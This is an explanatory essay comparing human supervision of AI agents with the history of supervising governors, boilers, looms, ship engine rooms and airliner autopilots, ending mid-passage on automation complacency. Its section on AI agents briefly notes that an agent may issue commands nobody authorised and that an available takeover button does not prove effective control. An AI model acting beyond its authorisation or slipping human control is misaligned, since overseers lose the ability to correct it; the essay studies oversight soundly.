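# Autonomous AI and the loss of human supervision, compared with earlier machinery

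## What supervising a machine involves, and the claim that AI removes it

Human supervision of a machine is the work people do to keep it safe and useful while it runs. In early factories and boiler houses, an operator did much of this work, running or watching the machine from close enough to stop it. Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, has since moved many operators to control rooms and removed others altogether. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, help to set welfare benefits and change software for long stretches, often with nobody watching each step. Writers disagree about whether this is a break with earlier machinery or a further stage of the same process. The answer affects what supervision can still achieve and who should be held responsible for the harm when it fails.

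The historian Yuval Noah Harari holds that AI is a break from earlier machinery. At a London festival in 2023, he called it "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat that could wipe us out*). He contrasted it with the atomic bomb, since a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He later told an audience at Davos that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent," according to Digital Watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Harari compares AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or kill someone, a choice that the holder of an ordinary knife makes. *Artificial Intelligence*, his short essay about his book *Nexus*, draws a similar contrast with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. He concludes there that the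 main risk is that people will lose control of the technology.

Knives, presses and bombs suit Harari's claim because they do nothing until somebody uses them. Thermostats and the regulators that held steam engines at a steady speed fit it less well, because both respond to changing conditions with no person present. If "deciding" means only acting without a person's say-so, machines did it long before AI. Harari's claim is more interesting on a stronger reading, in which an AI system selects actions that nobody specified.

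The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They compare supervising AI to factory work, where machines took over most of the manual labour and people now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. They expect a growing share of all jobs to consist of controlling AI in similar ways. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

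Their current position is less relaxed than that of the 2025 essay, although they still look to institutions for the remedy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. But they now say that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and they want society's defences to centre on resilience, which is roughly the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

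Harari discusses what the machine can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss what the people around it can do. Both views could be true of the same system. Finding where they conflict requires dividing supervision into its parts.

### Four jobs, and a boiler

Supervising a machine involves watching it, understanding what its behaviour means, intervening when something is wrong, and answering for the result. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their definition of human oversight on watching and intervening, which people must do deliberately and to reduce risk. They treat understanding as a precondition, because an overseer who cannot recognise a fault will not know when to act. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people answerable for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

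A machine can take over some of these jobs and leave the others to people. A household thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. This fixed rule takes over watching the temperature and the routine part of intervening, but none of the understanding. The thermostat cannot distinguish an open window from a hard frost, because both produce the same low reading, and a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide into the kitchen can hold the room at exactly 20 degrees. Catching the leak takes a person, or a second device that somebody thought to install. People also still do the answering, since the householder pays the gas bill and the fitter or the landlord will face questions about the leak.

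A home boiler runs unattended overnight, yet few householders would say they had lost control of it. They chose the temperature, they know roughly what the boiler will do, and safety devices limit the damage it can cause. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses its own steps and acts on them without a person's approval. The boiler has almost none, although it is highly automated. Much of the argument about AI fails to distinguish automation from autonomy.

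The same division of jobs appeared in workplaces, where machines took over most of the activity and operators remained responsible for the outcome. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that, over the previous 15 years, automation had created more and more jobs in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

### In, on and out of the loop

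Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's position as in, on, or out of the loop, terms long used in the debate on autonomous weapons. When a person is in the loop, nothing happens until they act or approve. When a person is on the loop, the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. When people are out of the loop, nobody watches or approves while the system acts, though people may review the results later.

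Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial image with a causal test. A person is in the loop if a process cannot produce an output, such as a decision or an action, without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A manager who must sign every letter is a gate, even if each signature takes two seconds and no thought. A guard who watches a screen all night and does not intervene is a switch. The guard has changed none of that night's outputs, but would have stopped a bad one.

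The same person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can influence it only by adjusting the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux still count such advance settings, and periodic review of a system's logs, as ways of being on the loop. Under the simpler three-way division, the human is out of the loop in both cases while the system acts. The timing of supervision matters more than its label, because a reviewer who reads Tuesday's logs on Friday can change what the system does next week but cannot undo what it did on Tuesday.

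An older approach ranks machines by their degree of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, gave engineers a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer chooses, acts and ignores the person. In a version that Thomas Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On the scale, this is just one more increment, but Baum and Laux locate the change from gate to switch between these two levels. If the operator has left the room, the work stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

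Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person to approve every action can protect people less than giving someone the ability to interrupt the system. Someone who clicks "approve" on every item without judging any of them is in the loop but oversees nothing, whereas a person with the preparation and the means to interrupt can reduce risk without acting on most outputs. They read the oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act as requiring this ability to interrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view on economic grounds. They argue that reviewing every action gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving everything without judging it or a less safe competitor wins. Both arguments concern how oversight is structured, and they leave open how quickly real approvers stop paying attention.

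### What an overseer needs

A place in the causal chain is therefore not enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and gives four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Overseeing a factory robot might require a working stop button, while for a program that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, above all that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. The overseer can be ignorant of much else. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues imagine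 a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. The last condition, fitting intentions, excludes an overseer who has all the necessary means but uses them badly, such as a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. Oversight is effective when such a person has fitting intentions as well. If an operator has so little time to read a warning that nobody could understand it, the operator lacks epistemic access. The oversight is then ineffective, and for the same reason the employer has no grounds for blaming the operator.

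Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague because different settings require different amounts of knowledge and power. A more serious limitation is that their four conditions describe a capable person but do not guarantee a good result, since someone who meets them all could still miss a rare fault. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

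A small field study indicates, though, that the conditions are useful for diagnosis. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Their job included reading at least five anonymised conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and giving feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors doubted that their interventions mattered, and a redesigned interface did not remove the doubt. They had reason to doubt it, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback first, and the course used it to update the assistant only once. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common this is, but these tutors clearly had very little causal power, although they could watch and understand the assistant.

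### What AI agents change

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with the tools available to it. It is now usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, stress that an agent also needs software that turns the model's output into commands, an environment in which the commands take effect, and a person or institution that delegates the authority to act. The agent runs in a cycle in which the model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. An agent asked to repair a faulty program might run a test, read the error message and edit a file that nobody had mentioned.

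Harari's contrast points to a real difference here. The designer of a thermostat specified both of its actions and could test each one, but nobody writes an agent's steps in advance. If an agent can choose among ten actions at every step, a twenty-step task has 10²⁰ possible sequences, too many to list or test. Ordinary software can also have more paths than anyone can run, but a programmer wrote each branch and a colleague can read it. A learned model has no written branches to review. According to Zhu and Cai, in each cycle the model must choose the right subgoal, fill in the command correctly, recognise a result that is incomplete or that an adversary has tampered with, keep track of what matters and stop for the right reason. The model may also issue a correct command that nobody authorised.

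Narayanan and Kapoor accept that complex learned systems are hard to test. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only before that happens. The tool only raised alerts, whereas an AI agent takes actions itself, and an early mistake can carry over into every later step.

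They propose limiting what the steps can do, so that nobody has to foresee them all. From computer security they take the principle of least privilege, under which a system has access only to what its task requires. They also recommend making actions reversible and adding circuit breakers that halt the system when it crosses a preset safety threshold. Similar limits let a householder leave the boiler on overnight. Zhu and Cai agree that such limits matter a great deal. In their view, a narrow coding agent whose changes people can test and compare with the previous version may be easier to verify than a stronger model that navigates an account by reading the screen. However, in the evidence they reviewed, which runs to August 2026, the range of actions open to agents had grown more convincingly than the means of checking and undoing those actions. They also warn against treating an available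 takeover button as proof of effective control.

So the disagreement is about whether organisations will impose the limits and keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, which would make it less legible and harder to control. They expect market pressure to counter this temptation, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That seems optimistic where the firm saves the operator's wages and somebody else suffers the accident. They recognise this problem and look to regulation to make firms bear the cost of such accidents. One of their examples of an industry that competed by neglecting safety is the nineteenth-century American steamboat trade.

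## Steam engines, boilers and looms: how machines came to run unattended

By the time American steamboats were bursting their boilers, steam engines in British mills had been controlling their own speed for decades. Some parts of a steam plant still needed a constant attendant, while others did not. Engineers automated one task at a time, starting with those where a simple device could detect the fault. The machines followed rules their builders had fixed and did not learn.

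### The governor

A steam engine that drives a mill speeds up when workers disconnect machines from it and slows down when they connect more. James Watt's centrifugal governor of 1788 corrected the speed mechanically, so no one had to stand at the steam valve and do it by hand. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton had seen a similar device controlling the millstones at the Albion Mill in London. The two men tried to keep their version secret, but a rival copied it in 1793, and it spread through England over the next ten years. *Feedback Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, gives a figure of more than 75,000 governors in England by 1868.

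The governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, attached to a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens. Engineers call this feedback control, because the device measures the result of its own action and uses it to correct what it does next.

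Early governors had a drawback that Kang (2016), in *Origin of Stability Analysis*, calls an offset or steady-state error. Suppose an engine should run at 60 revolutions a minute and needs its valve half open under the normal load. For every extra revolution per minute, the governor closes the valve by five percentage points. Workers now disconnect some machines, and the lighter load needs a valve only 30% open. The engine has more steam than it needs, so it speeds up:

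| Speed (revolutions per minute) | Valve opening | Opening the load needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30% | Engine speeds up |
| 62 | 40% | 30% | Engine still speeds up |
| 64 | 30% | 30% | Speed holds steady |

The engine then stays at 64. If it slowed to 60, the balls would drop to their old position and the valve would be half open again, which is too far for the lighter load. The valve stays less than half open only while the engine runs fast enough to hold the balls above that position.

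The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), gave the general formula:

final speed = V + (P − R) / F

Here V is the normal speed, P the driving power, R the resistance, and F the strength of the governor's correction for each unit of excess speed. In the example, P and R are measured in points of valve opening, so the speed is 60 + (50 − 30)/5 = 64. A governor twice as strong would halve the error to two revolutions, but no finite strength would remove it. Maxwell therefore distinguished "moderators", such as Watt's device, from true governors, which keep adjusting until no error remains. A true governor would keep closing the valve until the engine was back at 60.

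Maxwell noted that if engineers kept increasing a governor's power, they generally reached a point where a disturbance grew into a jerking oscillation instead of dying away. The oscillation increased until the governor reached the limit of its travel. A governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin did this, with what Maxwell called a "dancing motion". Maxwell wrote that inventors usually overlooked such behaviour because they concentrated on how the machine was designed to act.

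Even a machine with one simple rule could surprise its maker. But Maxwell wrote down the equation of motion for Jenkin's governor and derived the condition under which the oscillation would die out. The equation also pointed to a remedy, damping the movement with a weight hung in a thick liquid. For a more complicated governor with three moving pieces, he found two necessary conditions but could not show that they were sufficient.

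Improved governors could remove the steady error, but they still measured only speed. The water in the boiler could fall dangerously low while the engine held its set speed, and a bearing could wear for months before the speed changed. If a worker's hand caught in the gears and slowed the shaft, the governor opened the valve and supplied more steam. People in the engine house no longer had to monitor and correct the speed, but they still had to watch for everything else.

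### Boilers and their attendants

The boiler was the most dangerous thing attendants still had to watch. Boiler explosions in Britain killed 617 people and injured 997 between 1864 and 1874, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*.

A boiler can burst because the pressure is too high or because the metal has become too weak to hold a normal pressure. A safety valve relieves excess pressure. A weight or spring holds it shut until the pressure passes a set limit, when the steam pushes it open and escapes. The valve gives much less protection against weakened metal. Water carries heat away from the metal around the furnace, and if the level drops too far, that metal overheats and softens, and may burst at a pressure below the valve's limit. Scale, the mineral crust left by untreated water, can also cause overheating because it insulates the metal from the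 water.

An attendant could watch a boiler's water gauge and keep the level up, but could not see corrosion inside the boiler while it was working. Somebody had to examine it when it was cold and empty, and this supervision was less frequent and required more expertise.

The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1854 on a proposal by the engineer William Fairbairn, employed engineers to inspect the boilers of its members, who included cotton manufacturers. It backed its inspections and repairs with a guarantee, which gave it a financial reason to inspect properly. In 1896 the association reported that only one of the 44 explosions it had recorded in the past year involved a member's boiler, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history. This suggests the inspections helped, but firms that paid for inspection were probably more careful to begin with.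 Without the number of boilers inside and outside the association, nobody can calculate how much difference the inspections made.

The British state was slower to act on land boilers. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes government inquiries and frequent demands for action that did not lead to regular official inspection, although separate laws covered passenger steamships and railways. In the United States, Congress first tried to control steamboat explosions with an 1838 Act that concentrated on criminal negligence by captains and operators and proved ineffective, according to *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, a post on a mariners' forum. The 1852 Act turned to licensing and boiler inspection, which could reveal corroded plates that an engineer would miss even if the threat of prosecution might make him watch the gauge more closely.

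### Leaving the boiler alone

Before an owner could leave a boiler unattended, a device had to take over the attendant's most urgent task, putting out the fire when the water ran low. A low-water cut-off does this with a float or an electrical probe that stops the fuel supply when the level falls too far. It works best with oil or gas, since a bed of burning coal stays hot after the supply stops. The New Zealand Gazette's *Machinery Installations General Requirements* has a typical rule that oil-fired boilers running without manual supervision must shut off the fuel and sound an alarm if the water is low, the air supply fails or the flame goes out. It also normally requires at least two safety valves on every steam boiler.

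As these controls improved, regulators and industry bodies accepted longer absences. *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reported a "significant increase in unmanned boilers" and attributed it mainly to more reliable electronic controls. In New Zealand, a committee that included insurers, inspection bodies, employers and trade unions extended the limits for unattended steam boilers. The Bioenergy Association's *Code of Practice* gives stricter manufacturing standards and self-monitoring controls as the committee's reasons. The code, which WorkSafe New Zealand's *Design, Safe Operation, Maintenance and Servicing of Boilers* sets out in full, provides for two separate low-water lock-outs on unattended boilers, so that the second can still stop the fire if the first fails.

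A modern boiler can need anything from constant attendance to a visit every three days. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024) describes five arrangements for supervising industrial and commercial boilers in Britain. This industry guidance is not law, but following it will normally satisfy the relevant safety duties.

| Arrangement | Where the trained operator must be | What else protects the boiler |
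|---|---|---|
| Local control | Beside or near the boiler, within sight and earshot of the alarms | Basic controls |
| Fail-safe with alarm | On site and able to reach the boiler house within 5 minutes | The boiler shuts itself down after any malfunction |
| Automatic shutdown at set limits | Visits at least daily | Automatic shutdown, and a person on site who can respond to alarms |
| Remote monitoring | Visits at least every 24 hours | Automatic shutdown and a remote monitoring centre; a lost connection triggers an alarm |
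| Continuous remote monitoring | Visits at least every 72 hours | As above, with automatic checks of water chemistry; a lost connection also shuts the boiler down |

In every arrangement except local control, the boiler shuts itself down, so preventing an explosion does not depend on whether the operator arrives within five minutes or three days. The fuel should already be off when the operator sets out. The operator's job is to find the cause of the shutdown and decide whether the boiler can safely restart. The interval between visits matters more for faults that develop slowly, such as a change in water quality.

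The first person to respond to a boiler alarm may need very little knowledge. The Combustion Engineering Association's example of an adequate instruction is to press a red button if a red light comes on, then contact the duty operator. This meets the condition Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because the light shows there is a risk and the button is the right response to almost any fault. But people whose only job is to monitor alarms must not reset a boiler that has locked itself out. A trained operator must be present for the reset, and whenever the boiler warms up from cold.

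An "unattended" boiler also still needs people to oversee it. The guidance calls the 72-hour arrangement "extremely rare", partly because the monitoring equipment is expensive and partly because risk assessments uncover unforeseen problems. A highly automated boiler may still need a full-time operator if losing steam would seriously disrupt the factory. An owner who wants to reduce supervision must first review the boiler's design and the risk assessment. The owner, or the employer who controls the boiler, cannot pass legal responsibility for it to a contractor. If a repair is not finished by the examiner's deadline, the boiler must stay out of use.

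Sweden gives an outside inspector more control over how long the operator may be away. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Boilers*, updated in December 2025, covers the current rule for the larger or more hazardous boilers in classes A and B. Owners may replace constant supervision with periodic checks only if the boiler has equipment to prevent low liquid levels, excessive temperatures and insufficient flow. An accredited inspection body tests the boiler and certifies how often someone must check it and how quickly an operator must arrive after an alarm. The employer must put the operator's duties in writing and ensure constant monitoring during start-up. Certified operators must pass a renewal test after five years, according to the certification company Kiwa's *Kravspecifikation pannoperatör* (2025).

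### Engine rooms at sea

Many ships leave their engine rooms empty for part of the day, even though they cannot call in a technician at sea. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) uses the term "periodically unattended machinery spaces" for these rooms, and requires the ship to be as safe as one with engineers on watch in the engine room. *Unattended machinery spaces*, by the ship survey company DNV, bases its survey rules on this regulation.

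Much of the safety of a ship with an unattended engine room depends on getting an alarm to someone who can act. Under SOLAS, the alarm system must indicate any fault that needs attention, sound in the engine control room or at the propulsion controls, and connect to the engineers' public rooms and at least one engineer's cabin. It must also alert the bridge when the officer on watch needs to know or act. If nobody attends to an alarm within a limited time, the system must sound a general call for the engineers.

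Fire was an early concern. The *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from the United Nations shipping agency IMO, advised that fire alarms should look and sound different from all other alarms and reach both the bridge and a responsible engineer. In port, when the bridge might be empty, the alarm should sound wherever a responsible officer was on duty. The system should switch automatically to emergency power if its main supply failed, and crews should test it with simulated smoke or flames.

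An alarm is only useful if the engineer can tell what it means. IACS's *Alarms, remote indications and safeguards for main reciprocating I.C. engines* (2013), from the association of the main ship classification societies, requires displays that make faults easy to identify. If the displays are in several control stations, a master display must show which station has the alarm. In January 2026 an IMO subcommittee discussed safety in machinery spaces. The Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology has asked the IMO for separate standards for engine-room alarms. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports the institute's view that applying the rules for bridge alerts to engine-room alarms would endanger seafarers.

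Automatic shutdown can be more dangerous on a ship than in a factory. Shutting down a factory boiler usually leaves people inconvenienced but safe, but a shutdown that protects a ship's engine may cause the ship to run aground if it is in a narrow channel. This is one reason the officer on the bridge needs to know about an engine fault, even though the officer cannot repair it.

### Looms that stop themselves

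A power loom passes a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread, the weft, between lengthwise threads called the warp. The usual fault was a broken thread. If the loom kept running after a break, it made flawed cloth until somebody noticed, so a weaver without automatic help had to keep watching every loom.

The stop-motion replaced this part of the watching. For the weft, a small fork sits where the thread should cross. The thread pushes against the prongs and tilts the fork clear of a moving hook. If the thread is missing, the hook catches the fork, and this movement disconnects the loom from its power. For the warp, each thread holds up a thin metal strip. When the thread breaks, the strip falls and either blocks a moving bar or closes an electrical contact, which stops the loom. With both devices, the loom runs only while the thread is in place, so no person has to signal a break.

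A weaver still had to refill the shuttle on a loom that stopped itself when a thread broke. The Northrop loom, which the Draper company introduced in Massachusetts in the 1890s, inserted a full bobbin into the shuttle while the loom ran. James Northrop's mechanism let the weaver walk away from a loom that was running properly, and a warp stop-motion kept the loom from weaving yards of bad cloth if a warp thread broke in the weaver's absence. In Japan, Sakichi Toyoda's Type G loom of 1924 could replace the whole shuttle while running, and it stopped itself when a thread broke.

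A Lancashire weaver in the late nineteenth century commonly looked after four ordinary power looms, while American weavers often had six or eight. With Northrop looms, American mills could give one weaver about twenty, and later automatic looms, including Toyoda's, raised the number to thirty or more. These figures are rough because fine or weak yarn broke more often and needed more attention. Part of the increase came from reassigning the weaver's work rather than eliminating it, since mills had other people fill the bobbin magazines or repair the looms.

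The weaver's job changed as well. Weavers could watch four looms for faults, but with thirty they mostly went to the ones that had stopped. This worked for broken threads, but a stain or a pattern error that left every thread intact would not stop the loom, so somebody still had to inspect the cloth. Thread detectors also did not protect workers who reached into the moving parts.

### The man with the red flag

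The best-known British rule about attending a machine is in the Locomotives Act 1865, which applied to steam-powered road engines, many of them large agricultural machines. The Act required at least three people to drive or conduct each engine, but this had little to do with watching the mechanism. One of the three had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, help horses to pass and signal the driver to stop when necessary. The Act also limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. An 1861 Act had required a crew of two and allowed ten and five miles an hour, so the law became stricter before it was relaxed.

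Parliament relaxed the rule in stages. In 1878 it dropped the flag in England and let the attendant walk 20 yards ahead, though some local authorities still demanded a flag. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons from these restrictions if they gave off no visible smoke or vapour in normal use and pulled no more than one other vehicle. These vehicles were legally carriages and had to carry a bell or similar warning device and, at night, a lamp. They could travel at up to 14 miles an hour unless regulations set a lower limit.

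The 1896 Act created a category for smaller, cleaner machines after a year of lobbying by the new motor industry. These machines still needed a driver, but Parliament removed the requirement for a person whose main task was to protect everyone else on the road. It would be misleading to present this as foolish regulation giving way to progress, because the Act did not declare the older machines safe to run without attendants. Heavier machines kept additional attendants for much longer. The *Road Traffic Act 1960* still required two people to drive or attend a "locomotive", a term that by then excluded ordinary cars.

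### When owners could walk away

Boilers and looms became safe enough to leave unattended because their important faults were few and known, and a simple device could detect each one. Low water in a boiler moves a float, and a broken warp thread in a loom drops a strip of metal. Early builders had not listed every danger before they let their machines run. Engineers and inspectors learned about the faults over decades in which boilers killed hundreds of people, and Maxwell's work on governors came 80 years after Watt's.

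Detecting a fault was useful only because the machine could then do something safe, usually stop. A loom can stay stopped until the weaver comes, with little harm. A boiler stays hot and under pressure after its fuel is cut off, but it stops adding heat. Stopping works less well for ships, and their rules rely more on alerting people quickly. In each case the alarm had to reach somebody who could act on it, and the most cautious arrangement for boilers treats a broken connection to the monitoring centre as a fault itself.

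Someone also had to be responsible for a machine left unattended. For a British boiler, that is the owner or the employer who controls it, and an examiner can keep the boiler out of use. This is more workable than blaming whichever operator was nearby, because the owner or employer can pay for a second cut-off and is responsible before an explosion as well as after one.

People had stopped making each correction to industrial machines long before computers arrived. A weaver, for example, did not approve every pass of the shuttle. The popular contrast between AI and earlier machinery is therefore wrong if it means that those machines always needed a person beside them.

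These machines differed more clearly from autonomous AI in what they could do unattended. A loom might produce bad cloth, but it would not switch to another task. The builders of looms and boilers could connect each known danger to a measurement and a response. An AI agent that picks its own steps may have no equivalent of a boiler's water level to measure. A driverless car also cannot always make itself safe by stopping where it is.

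## Airliner autopilots: people asked to watch a reliable machine

Stopping is not a safe option for an airliner in flight either. When its automation disconnects, the pilots, who spend most of a long flight watching the autopilot, have to keep the aircraft flying while working out what has gone wrong. Autopilots and flight-control computers follow fixed rules, as the governor and the low-water cut-off did, but have many more of them.

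On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. The Airbus A330's engines and control surfaces responded correctly to the pilots until impact.

### Air France 447

The A330 measures its airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode, a form of what Airbus calls alternate law. In this mode, the computers no longer enforced their normal limit on how steeply the wings could meet the air, so the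 pilot could exceed it with the stick.

That limit protects against a stall. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The air stops flowing smoothly over it, and the wing loses lift. This can happen even with the engines at full power. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 hours of flying experience, and the other had 6,547.

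| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again; the aircraft has climbed by about 2,000 feet |
| 0:46 | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot flying selects full power and keeps pulling up |
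| 1:37 | The captain returns; within seconds the warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12 | The pilot flying lowers the nose and the warning starts again |
| 4:12 | The ground-proximity alarm sounds |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. Air France had a procedure for doubtful airspeed, but neither copilot called for it. Investigators would have expected the crew to diagnose the problem quickly and, where necessary, hold a safe pitch and thrust.

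Nothing in the cockpit identified the fault. The computers had detected the inconsistent speed readings, but the screen that lists failures showed only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times, and just before the long stall warning it indicated a climb. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack.

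The stall warning made matters worse. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying then pulled up, and the warning stopped. Anyone who judged their last action by the warning would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

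Neither copilot ever mentioned a stall. BEA's investigators think the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, since he said he had that impression, reduced the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The aircraft was also shaking, which happens on an A330 only near a stall, but the copilots' training had linked shaking with excessive speed too. The position of the nose was also misleading, because in the last recorded data it pointed 16 degrees above the horizon, as if the aircraft were climbing, while the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forward.

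BEA also studied earlier incidents in which A330s and similar aircraft lost their speed readings, and those crews had reacted in some of the same ways as these two pilots. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and none used the emergency manoeuvre for doubtful airspeed. However, the earlier aircraft did not stray far from their flight paths. In this accident, BEA attributes the first pull on the stick to surprise, but has only hypotheses for why the pilot kept pulling. Crews in general were therefore prone to distrust the warning, but the sustained climb may have been particular to this crew.

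### Bainbridge's ironies

Twenty-six years before the crash, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people in the copilots' position would struggle. Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observes that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the remaining tasks to operators. Those tasks usually include taking over when something abnormal happens. Operators then need more skill than usual, but automation has taken away the routine work that kept them skilled.

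Physical skill suffers first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Maxwell found much the same problem in governors that corrected too strongly. Bainbridge warns that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a process may control it like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. The pilot flying on Air France 447 moved his stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings, and BEA found that these large inputs kept the aircraft rolling.

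Knowledge also fades without use, and Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace practice. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but neither copilot had practised flying by hand at those altitudes. They had done their stall exercises in a simulator at low altitude, and they knew the warning was coming.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When the captain of flight 447 returned to the cockpit, alarms were going off, the aircraft was already falling, and his two colleagues could not explain why.

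Bainbridge's other main argument is that people are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. She cites experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can be used instead, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and with more information, Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

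Some operators resisted the role. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

Air France 447 is much better evidence that pilots struggle to take over from an autopilot than that they fail to watch it. A loud alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying took the controls at once. The crew's difficulties began after that, so inattention did not cause them to miss the failure.

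### Complacency in the laboratory

Automation complacency is a drop in how closely people monitor a machine that usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured it in 40 people using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed.

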